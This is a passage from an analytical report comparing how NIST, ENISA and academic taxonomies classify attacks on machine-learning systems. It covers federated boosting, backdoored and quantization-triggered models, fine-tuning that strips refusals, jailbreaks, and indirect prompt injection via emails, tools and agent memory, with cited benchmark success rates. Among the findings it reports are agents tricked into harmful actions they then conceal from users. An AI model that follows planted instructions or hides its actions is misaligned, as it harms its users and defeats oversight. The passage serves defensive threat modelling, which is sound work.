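The hash check is useless against altered code, because the poisoned weights are the ones that training really produced.

NIST does not apply the split consistently, so readers cannot reliably infer the capability behind an attack from its name. The 2025 glossary defines model poisoning as poisoning that "operates through" model control, but elsewhere it describes the same attack as modifying the training process. The dropout attack appears under model poisoning, although the attacker interferes with randomness, which the capability list puts under source code control. Vassilev and colleagues also describe architectural backdoors, which are malicious changes to a network's structure rather than its parameter values. The nearest capability is source code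 control, since engineers define a network's structure in code.

### Federated updates

In federated learning, organisations (the clients) train a model together without pooling their data. A server distributes the current model, each client trains it on its own data and sends back an update, and the server combines the updates into a new version. A client that sends a made-up update changes the parameters directly, so NIST counts this as model control, although each client controls only part of the result.

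Suppose ten mail providers train the spam filter together, and the server averages their updates. Nine have no mail containing "zephyr" and send an update of 0 for that word. The tenth is malicious and wants a weight of −10, so it sends −100, and the average is −10. NIST calls this kind of attack model replacement or boosting. The attacker exaggerates its update to make up for the averaging.

The server could limit every update to between −5 and 5. The malicious client would then lower the weight by only 0.5 per round and need 20 rounds to lower it by 10. If the server instead discarded the highest and the lowest update for each word, a single malicious client would have no effect. Two colluding clients could still succeed by each sending −80. The server would discard one −80 and one zero, then average the other −80 with the seven remaining zeros, which gives −10 again.

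Vassilev and colleagues report that many aggregation rules try to identify and exclude malicious updates, but that determined attackers can evade them by building the rule's constraints into the attack. Limiting the size of updates helps somewhat but usually reduces accuracy. Attacks that make the shared model worse for everyone usually require the attacker to control a large percentage of the clients.

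Most federated backdoors fade if the malicious clients stop taking part regularly, because honest updates overwrite them. They last longer when the attacker puts them in the parameters that the model uses least. "Zephyr" is an extreme case, because no honest provider's update ever changes the backdoored weight.

### Malicious pre-trained models

An attacker who publishes a model for others to adopt controls every parameter in it, but doesn't need to build it from scratch. Vassilev and colleagues describe TrojNN, an attack that derives a trigger from a network someone else has trained and then retrains the network on outside data containing that trigger.

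If the seller of the email assistant fine-tunes such a model on its own examples, the backdoor may remain. Vassilev and colleagues cite studies in which backdoors persisted after downstream users fine-tuned a model, and others in which they persisted through additional safety training. An earlier design, the latent backdoor, survives when the victim retrains only a network's last few layers.

Testing a downloaded model may not help if the seller compresses it afterwards. Quantization compresses a model by storing its parameters at lower precision, which reduces the memory and computation it needs. Vassilev and colleagues report that attackers can exploit common quantization methods so that a model looks harmless at full precision but is harmful once quantized.

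Rounding a model's weights can introduce a flaw. Suppose a simple spam filter gives "pills", "free" and "order" a weight of 0.4 each, so an advertisement with all three words scores 1.2 and goes to the spam folder. If the provider rounds the weights to whole numbers, all three become 0 and the advertisement reaches the inbox. Tests run before the rounding would not have found the problem.

A downloaded model file can also contain malicious code alongside its parameters. In the 2024 edition, Vassilev and colleagues explain that several common formats, including pickle and the formats used by PyTorch and TensorFlow, let a file run arbitrary code when somebody loads it. This happens during deserialization, when a program rebuilds an object in memory from a stored file. They cite recorded vulnerabilities in TensorFlow and in neural network tools' use of pickle, and recommend safer formats such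 as safetensors.

A single download could therefore give its publisher both model control, through the weights, and the ability to run code on the victim's machine. A safer file format prevents the code from running but does not remove a backdoor in the weights.

### What replaced source code control

In the January 2024 edition, Vassilev and colleagues gave source code control the same definition on the generative AI list as on the predictive AI list. They added that attackers can use model-sharing repositories such as Hugging Face to publish malicious models or to wrap harmless ones in malicious code.

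The March 2025 edition classifies malicious models under model poisoning, which uses the newly listed capability of model control. It has no equivalent new entry for malicious code in model files and drops the section on deserialization, so model control replaced only part of the old entry. NIST does not explain the change, but the two editions contain some evidence of the reason.

One possible reason is that supply chain attacks became a separate class. In his slides on the 2025 edition, Vassilev lists them among the updates for generative AI. The edition's new index of attacks places them beside availability, integrity, privacy and misuse, with model poisoning as the only entry under supply chain attacks. The other four classes are goals, while this one describes how the attacker's material reaches the victim. An attacker who uses that route still has some goal and needs some capability.

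This explanation is incomplete. The 2024 edition already had a section on supply chain attacks, directly after the list that included source code control. The 2025 index has the same supply chain class for predictive AI, and the predictive AI list still includes source code control.

NIST's exclusion of attacks on hosting platforms is another candidate, but it was already in the 2024 edition. A narrower statement in the 2025 section on generative AI supply chains is more informative. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge there that AI inherits the weaknesses of other software, including its reliance on third-party code, but they cover only attacks that exploit the "specific statistical and data-based properties" of machine learning.

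Three ways of tampering with a library that the assistant's seller installs show how far this goes:

- The altered library steals passwords from the seller's computers. The attack would work equally well on an accounting firm, so leaving it to ordinary cybersecurity makes sense. The recorded deserialization vulnerabilities belong here too, because the malicious code runs whatever the model has learned.
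- The altered library changes the loss while the seller fine-tunes the model. This exploits the way models learn, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did, and so is adversarial machine learning by NIST's own test.
- The altered library adds a hidden instruction to the text that it assembles for the model. This exploits the single channel that instructions and data share in a language model.

The limit on scope therefore justifies removing password theft and malicious file formats, but not the other two. Somebody classifying the altered loss would have to either call it model control, although the attacker never touches the parameters, or borrow source code control from the predictive list. Borrowing is better, because the seller then knows to check its libraries. Vassilev and colleagues may have left out source code control because so many builders of generative applications start from a finished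 model. But many of those builders also fine-tune the model, and run somebody's training code to do it.

### Fine-tuning interfaces and open weights

For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues define model control as the ability to modify a model's parameters, "such as through public fine-tuning APIs or openly accessible model weights". An API is an interface through which other programs send requests. Access to a fine-tuning API gives an attacker very different powers from access to the weights.

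A customer of a fine-tuning interface uploads examples, the developer trains a copy of the model on them, and the customer then uses that copy without seeing its parameters. If θ is the original model and T(θ, D) is the result of training it further on examples D, the customer can choose only D. The customer can therefore obtain only the models that T can produce from data the developer accepts.

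This customer meets both of NIST's definitions. Supplying the examples is training data control, usually of the whole fine-tuning set, including the answers, so the label limit doesn't apply. Changing the parameters is model control, but the customer can change them only by supplying examples. The two capabilities are easier to tell apart for predictive AI, because model control there doesn't have to pass through the victim's training data. NIST's examples are a trigger planted in the model and a made-up federated update.

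Someone who downloads open weights can run the same training as a customer of a fine-tuning interface, with any data and any settings, and can also edit the weights directly. If both start from the same weights, the downloader can produce every model the customer can, and others as well. The downloader also has white-box knowledge of the parameters, while the customer can change them without seeing them. A fine-tuning interface can still leak information, though. Vassilev and colleagues mention an attack that used fine-tuning to extract personal information from a model's pre-training data.

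When customers use the interface, the developer can screen the examples they upload, test the resulting model, and close their accounts. After releasing the weights, the developer can do none of this for copies that other people hold.

Both routes can weaken a model's refusals. NIST uses the term fine-tuning circumvention for fine-tuning that removes refusal behaviour or other safety measures built into the model. The poisoned examples of Souly and colleagues had this effect on two models, one of them fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface, but only for requests that contained a trigger. Although that result concerns a hidden backdoor, it also shows that a model's refusals can depend on parameters that a paying customer can change.

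The victim differs from one kind of model control to another, which the shared name hides.

| Route | What the attacker supplies | Can the attacker read the parameters? | Who uses the altered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting a company's weights file | New parameter values | Usually | The company's customers |
| Federated learning | An update, which the server combines with others | Yes, in the usual arrangement | Every participant |
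| Publishing a malicious model | A complete model | Yes | Anyone who adopts it |
| Fine-tuning interface | Training examples | No | The attacker, or users of the attacker's product |
| Open weights | New values or further training | Yes | The attacker, and anyone who takes a copy |

A stranger who fine-tunes a private copy of the email assistant's underlying model doesn't change the assistant. The people at risk are those the copy's outputs might harm. The seller needs to worry only if the altered copy ends up in the assistant, for example because an engineer downloads it from a repository, thinking it is the original.

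## Control of inputs: test data, queries and third-party content

An attacker who cannot change the training data or the model can still control some of the model's inputs once it is in use. For predictive AI, Vassilev and colleagues list two such capabilities: testing data control, the power to alter the samples a deployed model receives, and query access, the power to submit inputs to the model and see its predictions. For generative AI, they keep query access, drop testing data control and add resource control, the power to alter documents, web pages or other material that the model will process at runtime.

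### Altering an input and seeing an output

Somebody who submits an input usually gets the answer too, so the two predictive capabilities often go together, but an attacker can have one without the other. Kevin Eykholt and co-authors put black and white stickers on road signs and got a classifier to misread them. Anyone who did this on a public road would alter what every passing car's camera records, but wouldn't see how any car's model classified the sign. Conversely, a customer of an online image-recognition service can submit photographs and use the answers to copy the model, but doesn't alter other customers' photographs.

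A spammer with a test account has both powers. The people who tried to cheat ID.me, a face recognition service that several American state agencies used to verify identities, probably had both too. They supplied their own misleading input and presumably learned whether it had passed. According to Vassilev and colleagues, ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts in the second half of 2020 to fool it with masks, deepfakes or pictures of someone else.

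An attacker can carry out an energy-latency attack by sending queries, without reading the answers. The queries make the model do far more computation than usual, which can slow the service for everyone else.

An attacker can use query access in one place and testing data control in another. A vandal could buy a car of a kind already on the road, test sticker designs in front of its camera in a garage, and put the best design on a public sign. The vandal has query access in the garage and testing data control on the street. Vassilev and colleagues connect black-box evasion, in which the attacker knows nothing of the model's internals, with query access alone. Query access is enough when the attacker practises on the target itself, because the query that finally succeeds is also the attack. Recent methods usually need fewer than 1,000 queries to find a successful one.

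### Editing a file or editing the world

NIST's testing data control covers both types of attacker that Papernot and colleagues distinguish, those who edit the model's input directly and those who must go through the data pipeline.

Working through the pipeline gives the attacker less control. Suppose the attacker designs a sticker, z. The model receives g(z, v), where g stands for the camera and its software and v for the viewing conditions, such as distance, angle and light. The attacker can't choose v, and a sticker that works only from four metres away at noon is nearly useless. Expectation over transformation, one of the methods that Vassilev and colleagues describe, looks for the design that works best on average:

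z* ∈ arg max E_v[ A( g(z, v) ) ], over all possible designs z

A is the attacker's objective function, as in Biggio and Roli's formula, and E_v is the average over the viewing conditions the attacker expects.

Papernot and colleagues conclude that attacks on physical objects often need larger changes than attacks on files. Mahmood Sharif and co-authors printed patterns on glasses frames that made a face recognition model mistake the wearer for somebody else, but they had less success in getting it to name a particular person. Object detectors are harder to fool than classifiers, because the attacker must mislead them in several regions of the image at different scales.

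### What the answers are worth

Like NIST, Biggio and Roli count altering live inputs and training data as capabilities, but they treat the answers to queries as a source of knowledge. For example, the spammer's trial messages help the spammer estimate the weights more accurately, but they don't increase the changes the spammer can make.

The scheme therefore splits query access, counting the submitted input as capability and the answer as knowledge. This is inconvenient for a provider, who grants or refuses both together when opening an account.

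Papernot and colleagues call an attacker who can query a model and see its answers an oracle adversary, and suggest comparing attacks by the number of queries and the amount of information in each answer. In earlier work, Papernot and other co-authors created synthetic inputs, had a remote model label them, and trained a substitute on the results. They then used their full knowledge of the substitute to compute misleading inputs, which they submitted to the real model. A neural network hosted by MetaMind, an online service, misclassified 84.24% of them, and in later work a model hosted by Amazon misclassified 96%. The 2016 survey lists these attacks under access to the "input only", which understates what the attacker needed, because the attacks also depended on the model's answers.

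What an attacker can do with queries also depends on how detailed the answers are and which settings users can choose. An attacker who sees confidence scores can estimate which small change to the input helps most, while one who sees only the final class has to search for the point where it changes. Some model extraction attacks solve equations for the model's parameters, and these fail when the service returns only the class. For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues say that query access varies with how much control users have over generation, such as setting the temperature (how random the choice of words is) or a bias towards chosen tokens, and with whether the service returns token probabilities. Providers can withhold these, which makes some attacks less effective but also takes useful features away from honest customers.

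### Why the supplier matters for generative AI

A spam filter computes its output f(x; θ) from the message x and the weights θ, regardless of who wrote the message. It therefore makes sense to ask whether an attacker can alter x.

The email assistant reads a context that several people have written. If s is the seller's system prompt, u the user's request and r₁, …, r_k the emails that the software has fetched, the context is

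c = s ⊕ u ⊕ r₁ ⊕ … ⊕ r_k

where ⊕ means joining texts end to end. The seller wants the model to follow s, to follow u within the limits that s sets, and to treat the emails as material with no authority at all. But the model's output is f(c; θ), and c is one sequence of tokens. The model has no separate input that records who wrote which part.

"Forward the contract to Dana" is a reasonable instruction from the user but an attack from a stranger, and the only difference is who supplied it. The stranger's email is new and correctly formatted, with no legitimate original to compare it with, so a definition based on perturbing a sample has little to apply to.

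In NIST's taxonomy, the system's primary user mounts a direct prompting attack through query access, and a third party mounts an indirect prompt injection through resource control. A direct attacker can read the reply and try again, while an indirect attacker normally sees nothing unless the planted text also creates a way to send information back, for example with an instruction to fetch a web address that contains the stolen data.

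The two attacks also call for different responses. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing the security of agents, points out that an agent facing indirect injection has to finish the user's legitimate task while resisting the planted instructions. An assistant that refuses to summarise a user's mail because one message is hostile gives the attacker a small success.

Application builders can mark which text comes from whom, and developers can train models to give some sources priority. Vassilev and colleagues list both among the defences and say that current defences don't fully protect against every technique. The marks are in the same sequence as the rest of the text, so an attacker can imitate them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which attackers did this. When the researchers reran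 successful attacks on other models, fake delimiters and fake user and assistant messages were among the three most effective strategies, with a success rate of around 30%.

### Six cases

The new division is easy to apply when the person who wrote the text also submitted it, or when software fetched the text from a stranger's web page. It is harder to apply in the following cases.

| Case | Who wrote the hostile text | How it enters the context | Nearest NIST capability |
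|---|---|---|---|
| Document in a retrieval store | Anyone who can add to the store | Search software selects it | Resource control |
| Image that a user uploads | A stranger | The user submits it | Resource control, with some strain |
| Shared conversation | Another participant | That participant typed it as a user | Query access or resource control |
| Tool's description | The tool's provider | The application loads it | Resource control |
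| Agent's stored memory | Somebody who influenced an earlier session | The agent retrieves its own note | Resource control or query access |
| Message from another agent | Whoever runs or has misled that agent | The other agent sends it | Depends on the agents' relationship |

The standard example of third-party content is a document. An attacker has to get the search software to select it and then has to make it influence the answer. Both steps are feasible. Vassilev and colleagues cite Phantom, an attack that needs only one poisoned document, and Neural Exec, whose optimised strings still work after software has cut documents into pieces and filtered them. If a developer gathered the same document for training, the attacker's capability would instead be training data control.

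A poisoned document needn't contain an instruction. It could contain only a false notice that a supplier's bank account has changed, and the assistant could repeat the wrong number to the user. NIST lists knowledge base poisoning as a technique of indirect prompt injection, which makes sense if attacks are grouped by the attacker's capability. But even a perfect separation of instructions from data wouldn't prevent this attack, because the assistant would be using the document as data, as designed.

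NIST's wording is ambiguous about whether an attack counts as indirect prompt injection when the user uploads an image that came from the attacker. Suppose a stranger sends the user a coupon with tiny text in it and suggests asking the assistant how to redeem it. The glossary defines indirect prompt injection as working through resource control "rather than through user-provided input", and the user provided this image. The main text describes indirect injection as the work of a third party who never interacts with the application, which fits the stranger. Another passage mentions material that enters the context "even if not provided directly" by the primary user, which could also include material the user does provide.

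Classifying the attack by who wrote the text is more useful. A seller who classed the coupon as a direct attack might monitor or ban the user, who is the victim. Unlike the sender of a hostile email, the stranger also needs influence over the user, and neither NIST list has an entry for that.

Attacks in a shared conversation are harder to classify by who wrote the input. Two colleagues might use the assistant in one thread, and one might tell it to give the other false budget figures. The attacker is a user with query access, but the victim is also a user, and NIST's definitions depend on who the primary user is. The instruction may also influence the model more than the same instruction in an email, because it arrives as a user's message.

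The first person might instead publish a link to a finished conversation, which a stranger opens and continues. The earlier messages are now part of the stranger's context, so their author is a third party who controls something the model reads at runtime, which is resource control. The author originally entered the same text through query access.

A tool's description tells the model what the tool does and how to call it. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, gives the example of a malicious server that offers tools through MCP, a protocol for connecting models to outside services. Instructions hidden in its tool descriptions lead the agent to send out private data. If the seller of the email assistant adds a calendar tool from such a server, the hidden text can enter the context of requests unrelated to calendars.

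A tool's provider can do more than the author of a planted document, because it receives whatever the agent sends when calling the tool and can choose its reply accordingly. An attacker in this position has resource control and sees part of the model's output, so it can adapt during an attack. NIST also mentions third-party plugins among the supply chain dependencies of AI systems, but does not define a separate capability for their suppliers.

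Some agents store notes in one session and retrieve them in another, so an injection in one session can cause harm in a later one. In one of Chu's examples, a document that an agent finds during a routine web search corrupts its long-term memory and influences an unrelated session weeks later. The attacker needed only resource control over the web page.

An attacker may also reach the assistant's memory with queries alone. Chu cites MINJA, a 2025 attack that does this with a 98.2% injection success rate, which presumably counts the records that reached the memory, not the harm they later did. If several users share the same memory, one of them can write something that the assistant will read while working for another. The attacker thus uses query access to gain a form of resource control. A seller who asked only which outside documents the assistant reads would miss this attacker.

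When agents exchange messages, it can be unclear who the user is. If an assistant exchanges messages with a hotel's booking agent, the hotel is an outside party writing text for the assistant to read, so a dishonest hotel has resource control. The assistant's seller might also split the work between a planning agent and a mail-reading agent. If a hostile email misleads the mail reader, it passes the attacker's requests to the planner in its own words. The planner acts as the mail reader's user, so a misled planner can send it hostile requests with a user's authority.

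At every step, tracing the text to the person who first influenced it leads back to resource control over an email. The seller can't tell from this how much authority the text had gained by the time it reached the second agent, so a description of this attacker has to include the route the text took.

### How often planted instructions succeed

Dziemian and colleagues ran their competition over three weeks, with $40,000 in prizes and 464 participants attacking agents built on 13 models. In each scenario, a user had given the agent a harmless task, and the participant controlled a fixed part of one outside source. One scenario closely matches the email assistant. The user asks the agent to check for urgent mail, and the participant writes a marketing email meant to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

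In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action, which a program checked, and its reply to the user concealed what had happened, which a language model judged. Seven scenarios tested only the action and two only the reply. After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes, a success rate of about 3.2%. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, at 8.5%. Participants successfully attacked Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards these rates, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of them.

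| Kind of agent | Scenarios designed | Where the attacker's text could be | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, such as shopping or finance | 18 | Messages or reviews in a tool's results | 4.82% |
| Computer use, through screenshots | 8 | Sidebars and advertisements | 3.13% |
| Coding | 15 | Comments, configuration files, descriptions of proposed changes | 2.51% |

These attackers had more than resource control. They could read the user's whole conversation and knew the exact action they had to bring about. They also saw the agent's response to each attempt before writing the next, which in effect gave them query access. A stranger who emails a real assistant has none of this, but may be able to practise on their own account. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn.

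Requiring concealment, by contrast, lowers the reported success rate. The Gemini 2.5 Pro agent carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also met the criteria for the reply. An attacker who wants to delete a file and doesn't mind if the user finds out a minute later would succeed more often than the table suggests.

The organisers also reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models to see how well they transferred. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model, succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker who can't query the target can therefore develop attacks on a substitute, as Papernot's team did with image classifiers, but the attacks are much more likely to transfer if the substitute is hard to attack.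 Newer models may also be harder to attack. Of these attacks, 16% succeeded on Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't in the competition, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) reports much higher rates. The benchmark gave agents 40 tasks, such as debugging and deployment, to do through a command line in an isolated environment, and planted instructions from a set of 56 attacks. Across 19 models and 41,824 attacked runs, a language model judged that 19.6% of attacks had succeeded, with rates for individual models from 3.2% to 41.9%. Automatic checks of what the agents had done gave an average of 15.4%.

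The two studies' averages aren't comparable. The competition counted every failed attempt by every participant, and a success usually counted only if it was hidden. Nguyen and colleagues used prepared attacks, ran each combination of model, task and attack once, and included several small or old models such as GPT-3.5-Turbo. Their attacks are closer to those of an attacker with only resource control, who must write the text in advance and never sees the agent.

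They also found that adding cautionary instructions to the prompt cut the attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3% in a group of runs where attacks had been especially successful. Text in the shared channel can therefore help the model discount other text there, but the instructions did not stop every attack, and on some models they also made the agent worse at its task.

### Do tools, memory and other agents need their own entries?

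In a short section on agents in NIST's 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues note that agents may have tools and memory, and that an attacker who hijacks one may be able to run code or steal data. They add no attacker capability to the taxonomy to cover this. Later frameworks for agents are more detailed.

Chu divides an agent into seven layers: foundation, cognitive, memory, tool execution, multi-agent coordination, ecosystem and governance. He argues that a list of attack types doesn't tell a designer where to put a defence. For example, existing surveys may call both a tampered input and a poisoned memory "adversarial inputs", although the first needs a defence in the model and the second needs one in the software that manages memory.

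The layers, like ENISA's assets, are parts of a system, so they don't specify what an attacker can do. For example, an attacker may reach the memory layer through a web page, a query or a bribed administrator. For an attacker who can only write text, the tool, memory and coordination layers mostly subdivide resource control by where the text enters.

Nguyen and colleagues divide third-party content more finely, labelling what the agent reads by 12 kinds of surface. They plant instructions in file names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output and archives. They also distinguish between text that is there from the start and text that appears while the agent works, such as an error message. An agent might trust the result of its own command more than a file it has found, even though an attacker can influence both.

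Some evidence suggests that an indirect injection's chance of success depends on where the attacker places it. In *LivePI* (2026), another benchmark of indirect injection, attacks by email succeeded between 2.0% and 20.0% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks through Gist, a service for sharing snippets of text, never succeeded against four of the models but succeeded 20.0% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro. A security team that tested its assistant only with hostile emails could easily misjudge the risk from other sources, although NIST puts them all under the same capability.

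Subdividing inputs by place does not show how long the attacker's text keeps working. A hostile web page affects one session, unless the agent saves something from it. Chu therefore adds a time scale, which separates attacks that act at once, those that last for a session, those that build up across sessions, and those that lie dormant in the model itself or have no single moment of attack. This adds to NIST's description, because two attackers who can write the same sentence into the same assistant differ greatly if the assistant forgets one sentence the same day and keeps the other for a year.

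Attacks that last beyond one session are also the least measured. Chu reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark that tested them. He sorted the papers alone, so others might place some of them differently. But the competition is an example of the gap, since it tested the agent for only a single turn. Its 0.5% result for Claude Opus 4.5 does not measure what would happen if the agent saved the marketing email's instruction and read it again every morning.

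## The same attacks classified under each framework

A hostile email, altered training code and a poisoned web page give an attacker different powers, but not every framework records the differences. The comparison below uses eight attacks:

1. Chosen-label backdoor: an attacker adds training samples that contain a trigger and picks their labels, as in BadNets.
2. Clean-label backdoor: an attacker adds samples that contain a trigger, but other people label them.
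3. Code backdoor: an attacker alters a library so that its training code plants a backdoor.
4. Malicious model: an attacker publishes a pre-trained model that already contains a backdoor.
5. Poisoned pages: an attacker publishes web pages that plant a backdoor when a developer gathers them for pre-training.
6. Refusal removal: a customer uses a fine-tuning interface to train a copy of a model to stop refusing harmful requests.
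7. Jailbreak: a user types a prompt that gets past the restrictions on a model's output.
8. Hostile email: a stranger sends the user of an email assistant a message that contains instructions for it.

In the first five attacks, the attacker also supplies the trigger once the model is in use. Each table cell gives the entry that best describes what the attacker can do, or several entries if the attack requires several capabilities. The table applies both NIST lists to every attack, and its last column uses threats from ENISA's 2020 report. A dagger marks a cell where a different classification would also be reasonable.

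| Attack | Barreno's influence axis | Papernot | NIST predictive | NIST generative | ENISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen-label backdoor | Causative | Data injection | Training data control, testing data control | Training data control | Backdoor/insert attacks on training datasets |
| Clean-label backdoor | Causative | Data injection † | Training data control, label limit, testing data control | Training data control | Backdoor/insert attacks on training datasets |
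| Code backdoor | Causative † | Logic corruption | Source code control, testing data control † | No entry † | Compromise of model frameworks † |
| Malicious model | Causative † | No entry † | Model control, testing data control † | Model control | Model backdoors |
| Poisoned pages | Causative | Data injection | Training data control, testing data control | Training data control | Backdoor/insert attacks on training datasets † |
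| Refusal removal | Causative | Data injection | Training data control † | Model control † | No entry † |
| Jailbreak | Exploratory | Access to input and output | Query access | Query access | No entry † |
| Hostile email | Exploratory | Access through the pipeline only † | Testing data control † | Resource control | No entry † |

### The contested cells

Barreno and colleagues tie causative attacks to the training data, so an attacker who edits only the training code fits neither of their classes exactly, though "causative" is closer because this attacker does alter training. Someone who publishes a malicious model has influenced a training run, but not the victim's, and the victim may never train anything. Biggio and Roli classify attacks that use such models under training data, and the table does the same.

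Papernot and colleagues' framework requires more detail because the classification depends on how the attacker interfered. The publisher of a malicious model could have poisoned its data, changed its training code or overwritten its parameters, and the framework has no category for overwriting parameters or for supplying a finished model. The clean-label backdoor counts as data injection in their ranking of attackers, although their review of actual attacks has no place for it. For the hostile email, "through the pipeline" fits because the assistant's software decides whether the message reaches the model. "Input only" would also be defensible because the text, unlike a photographed sticker, arrives unchanged. Either entry distinguishes the stranger who sent the email from a user who types a jailbreak and reads the reply.

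On NIST's predictive list, the hostile email counts as testing data control only if the sample is the whole context, which the stranger altered by adding a message. If the sample is the email itself, there was no original to alter and the cell should read "no entry". Refusal removal is also hard to classify on this list because the customer has both training data control and a limited form of model control. The table uses training data control because the predictive definition of model control doesn't mention fine-tuning. Vassilev and colleagues don't specify whether the attacker still needs testing data control for the code backdoor and the malicious model. The table includes it because these attackers have to supply a trigger.

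The generative definition does mention it, so the same customer has model control on that list, and one could add training data control. The code backdoor has no entry on that list because the 2025 edition dropped source code control, and model control is the closest substitute.

The ENISA column has the most doubtful cells because many of the agency's threats overlap. Three could cover the code backdoor. "Compromise of model frameworks" mentions backdoors in libraries, "unauthorized access to models' code" describes malicious code that exploits users' models and gains access to their data, and a third covers tampering with the training algorithm to make a model less accurate. The third fits worst, since a good backdoor barely changes accuracy. Poisoned pages could also go under "data poisoning" or, if the attacker works through a company that sells data, "compromise of data brokers/providers".

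Several entries in ENISA's annex come close to refusal removal, but none fits. "Manipulation of model tuning" is about hyper-parameters. "Model poisoning" means replacing a legitimate model file with a poisoned one, which is much narrower than NIST's definition. Another entry mentions end users whose inputs "de-train" a model, but it concerns AI that becomes less effective, and the customer wants an effective model that will help with anything. For the jailbreak and the hostile email, the nearest entry is "adversarial examples", which ENISA describes as containing perturbations that people can't see. A jailbreak is ordinary readable text, and the instructions in an email, even if hidden from the user, aren't slight changes to an existing input.

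### Counting the pairs

Eight attacks make 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs. A framework separates a pair if it has different entries for the two attacks, and merges it if the entries are the same. If either attack has no entry, the framework gives no comparison.

| Framework | Pairs separated | Pairs merged | Pairs with a missing entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barreno's influence axis | 12 | 16 | 0 |
| Papernot | 15 | 6 | 7 |
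| NIST predictive | 27 | 1 | 0 |
| NIST generative | 17 | 4 | 7 |
| ENISA | 7 | 3 | 18 |

NIST's predictive list separates the most pairs, although half of the attacks are on generative systems, partly because it allows combinations of powers. If the cells recorded only the power used to plant a backdoor and not the power used to trigger it, the list would also merge refusal removal with the chosen-label backdoor and with poisoned pages, and would separate 25 pairs. The influence axis has only two classes, so it can separate at most 16 pairs among eight attacks.

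The next table lists all the merged pairs. Its last column gives the information a defender would miss by knowing only the shared entry.

| Merged pair | Frameworks that merge it | What the defender doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen-label backdoor, poisoned pages | All five | Whether to check the people who label samples or filter text from the open web |
| Chosen-label backdoor, clean-label backdoor | Barreno, Papernot, NIST generative, ENISA | Whether checking labels could expose the poison |
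| Clean-label backdoor, poisoned pages | Barreno, Papernot, NIST generative, ENISA | Whether anyone other than the attacker chose the answers |
| Chosen-label backdoor, refusal removal | Barreno, Papernot | Whether the poison affects a model that others use or only the attacker's copy |
| Clean-label backdoor, refusal removal | Barreno, Papernot | Whether independent labeling already limits the attacker |
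| Poisoned pages, refusal removal | Barreno, Papernot | Whether the developer knows who supplied the data and can close an account |
| Malicious model, refusal removal | Barreno, NIST generative | Whether the person who uses the altered model has been deceived |
| Code backdoor, malicious model | Barreno | Whether retraining from scratch removes the backdoor or plants it again |
| Chosen-label backdoor, code backdoor | Barreno | Whether to search the stored data or the libraries |
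| Clean-label backdoor, code backdoor | Barreno | Whether removing unusual samples could help |
| Poisoned pages, code backdoor | Barreno | Whether models trained on other data will have the same backdoor |
| Chosen-label backdoor, malicious model | Barreno | Whether the company has the poisoned samples and can inspect them |
| Clean-label backdoor, malicious model | Barreno | Whether switching to another supplier's model would help |
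| Poisoned pages, malicious model | Barreno | Whether the model's developer is a victim or the attacker |
| Code backdoor, refusal removal | Barreno | Whether to review software or customers' uploads |
| Jailbreak, hostile email | Barreno | Whether to restrict the user or protect the user from a stranger |

No framework separates the chosen-label backdoor from poisoned pages by what the attacker can do. Both attackers add samples to the training data and choose the answers the model will learn. But a mail provider can often trace a mislabeled message to whoever labeled it, while a developer who gathers text from millions of sites usually can't question the people who wrote it. Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy can capture part of this difference through its stage-of-learning dimension, which distinguishes pre-training from fine-tuning.

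Some mergers also cause more serious problems for defenders than others. A developer who confuses refusal removal with a malicious model might scan downloaded models for backdoors and do nothing about its own fine-tuning customers. Confusing the two labeled backdoors matters less if the defence works on both. For example, NIST describes defences that look for the trigger in a trained model, which don't depend on how the attacker's samples got their labels. But Severi and co-authors found that some methods for removing poisoned samples were ineffective against clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers.

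### Changing one attack

The counts depend on the contested cells and the choice of attacks. The table below gives the number of separated pairs after each kind of change. In the last column, model extraction replaces the code backdoor. Extraction is exploratory under Barreno and colleagues' framework, requires input and output access under Papernot and colleagues', and uses query access on both NIST lists. ENISA lists it as "ML model confidentiality".

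| Framework | Original count | After changing contested cells | After swapping in model extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barreno's influence axis | 12 | 8, with no entry for the code backdoor or malicious model | 15 |
| Papernot | 15 | 21, with the malicious model as logic corruption | 14 |
| NIST predictive | 27 | 20, with no entry for the hostile email | 26 |
| NIST generative | 17 | 22, with the code backdoor as model control | 23 |
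| ENISA | 7 | 17, with the jailbreak and hostile email as adversarial examples | 7 |

With the swap, NIST's generative list gains six pairs, because the code backdoor was the only attack it couldn't classify. This brings it within three pairs of the predictive list. Papernot's categories lose a pair, because extraction requires the same access as a jailbreak. The influence axis overtakes Papernot's categories, although the definitions in both are unchanged.

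The eight attacks also favour the frameworks that concentrate on training, since six of them take place there. Replacing several of those six with attacks through tool descriptions, stored memory and messages between agents would produce many more mergers on both NIST lists. The counts are therefore useful for finding missing distinctions, but a small difference between two totals doesn't make one framework better. They also give every pair equal weight. A company that never trains a model needs to distinguish a jailbreak from a hostile email, but has no use for the distinction between two ways of labelling samples.

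### How NIST connects attacks to capabilities

Vassilev and colleagues link capabilities and attacks in two diagrams. The one for predictive AI has a circle for each of the three attacker goals. The outer ring of each circle lists the capabilities an attacker needs, and labels attached to the ring name the attacks. Attacks share a label when they need the same capabilities for the same goal. The diagram for generative AI adds a fourth circle for misuse and extra labels for particular kinds of attack, such as jailbreaking.

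Together with the accompanying text, the diagrams give this mapping:

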